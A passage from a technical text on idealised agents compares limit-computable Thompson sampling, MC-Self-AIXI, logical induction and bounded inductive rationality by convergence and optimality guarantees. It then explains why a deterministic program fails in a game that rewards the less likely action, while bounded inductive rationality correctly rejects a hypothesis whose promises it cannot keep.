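| Limit-computable Thompson sampling | No computable waiting time is enough | None that a program can compute | All must use the same oracle | Probability of ε-best responses tends to 1 in every computable game |
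| MC-Self-AIXI | 500 simulations | None proved | None needed to run | None for the approximation itself |
| Logical induction | Finite, but impractically long | No general rate of convergence | None needed | No efficient trader exploits the prices |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Slightly more than the hypotheses take | Holds only for long-run averages | None needed, but many outcomes are possible | The agent tests efficient hypotheses and follows those that keep their promises |

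The last two standards are easier to meet because they compare an agent only with efficient rivals. In the earlier game that always rewards the action its player is less likely to take, a deterministic program earns nothing, although the other action would have paid 1 in every round. It therefore fails completely by the standard of best responses. In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, a hypothesis might recommend the other action and promise a reward of 1. But whenever the agent follows that recommendation, its choice is predictable and the game rewards the opposite action. The agent never receives the promised reward, so it is right to reject the hypothesis.
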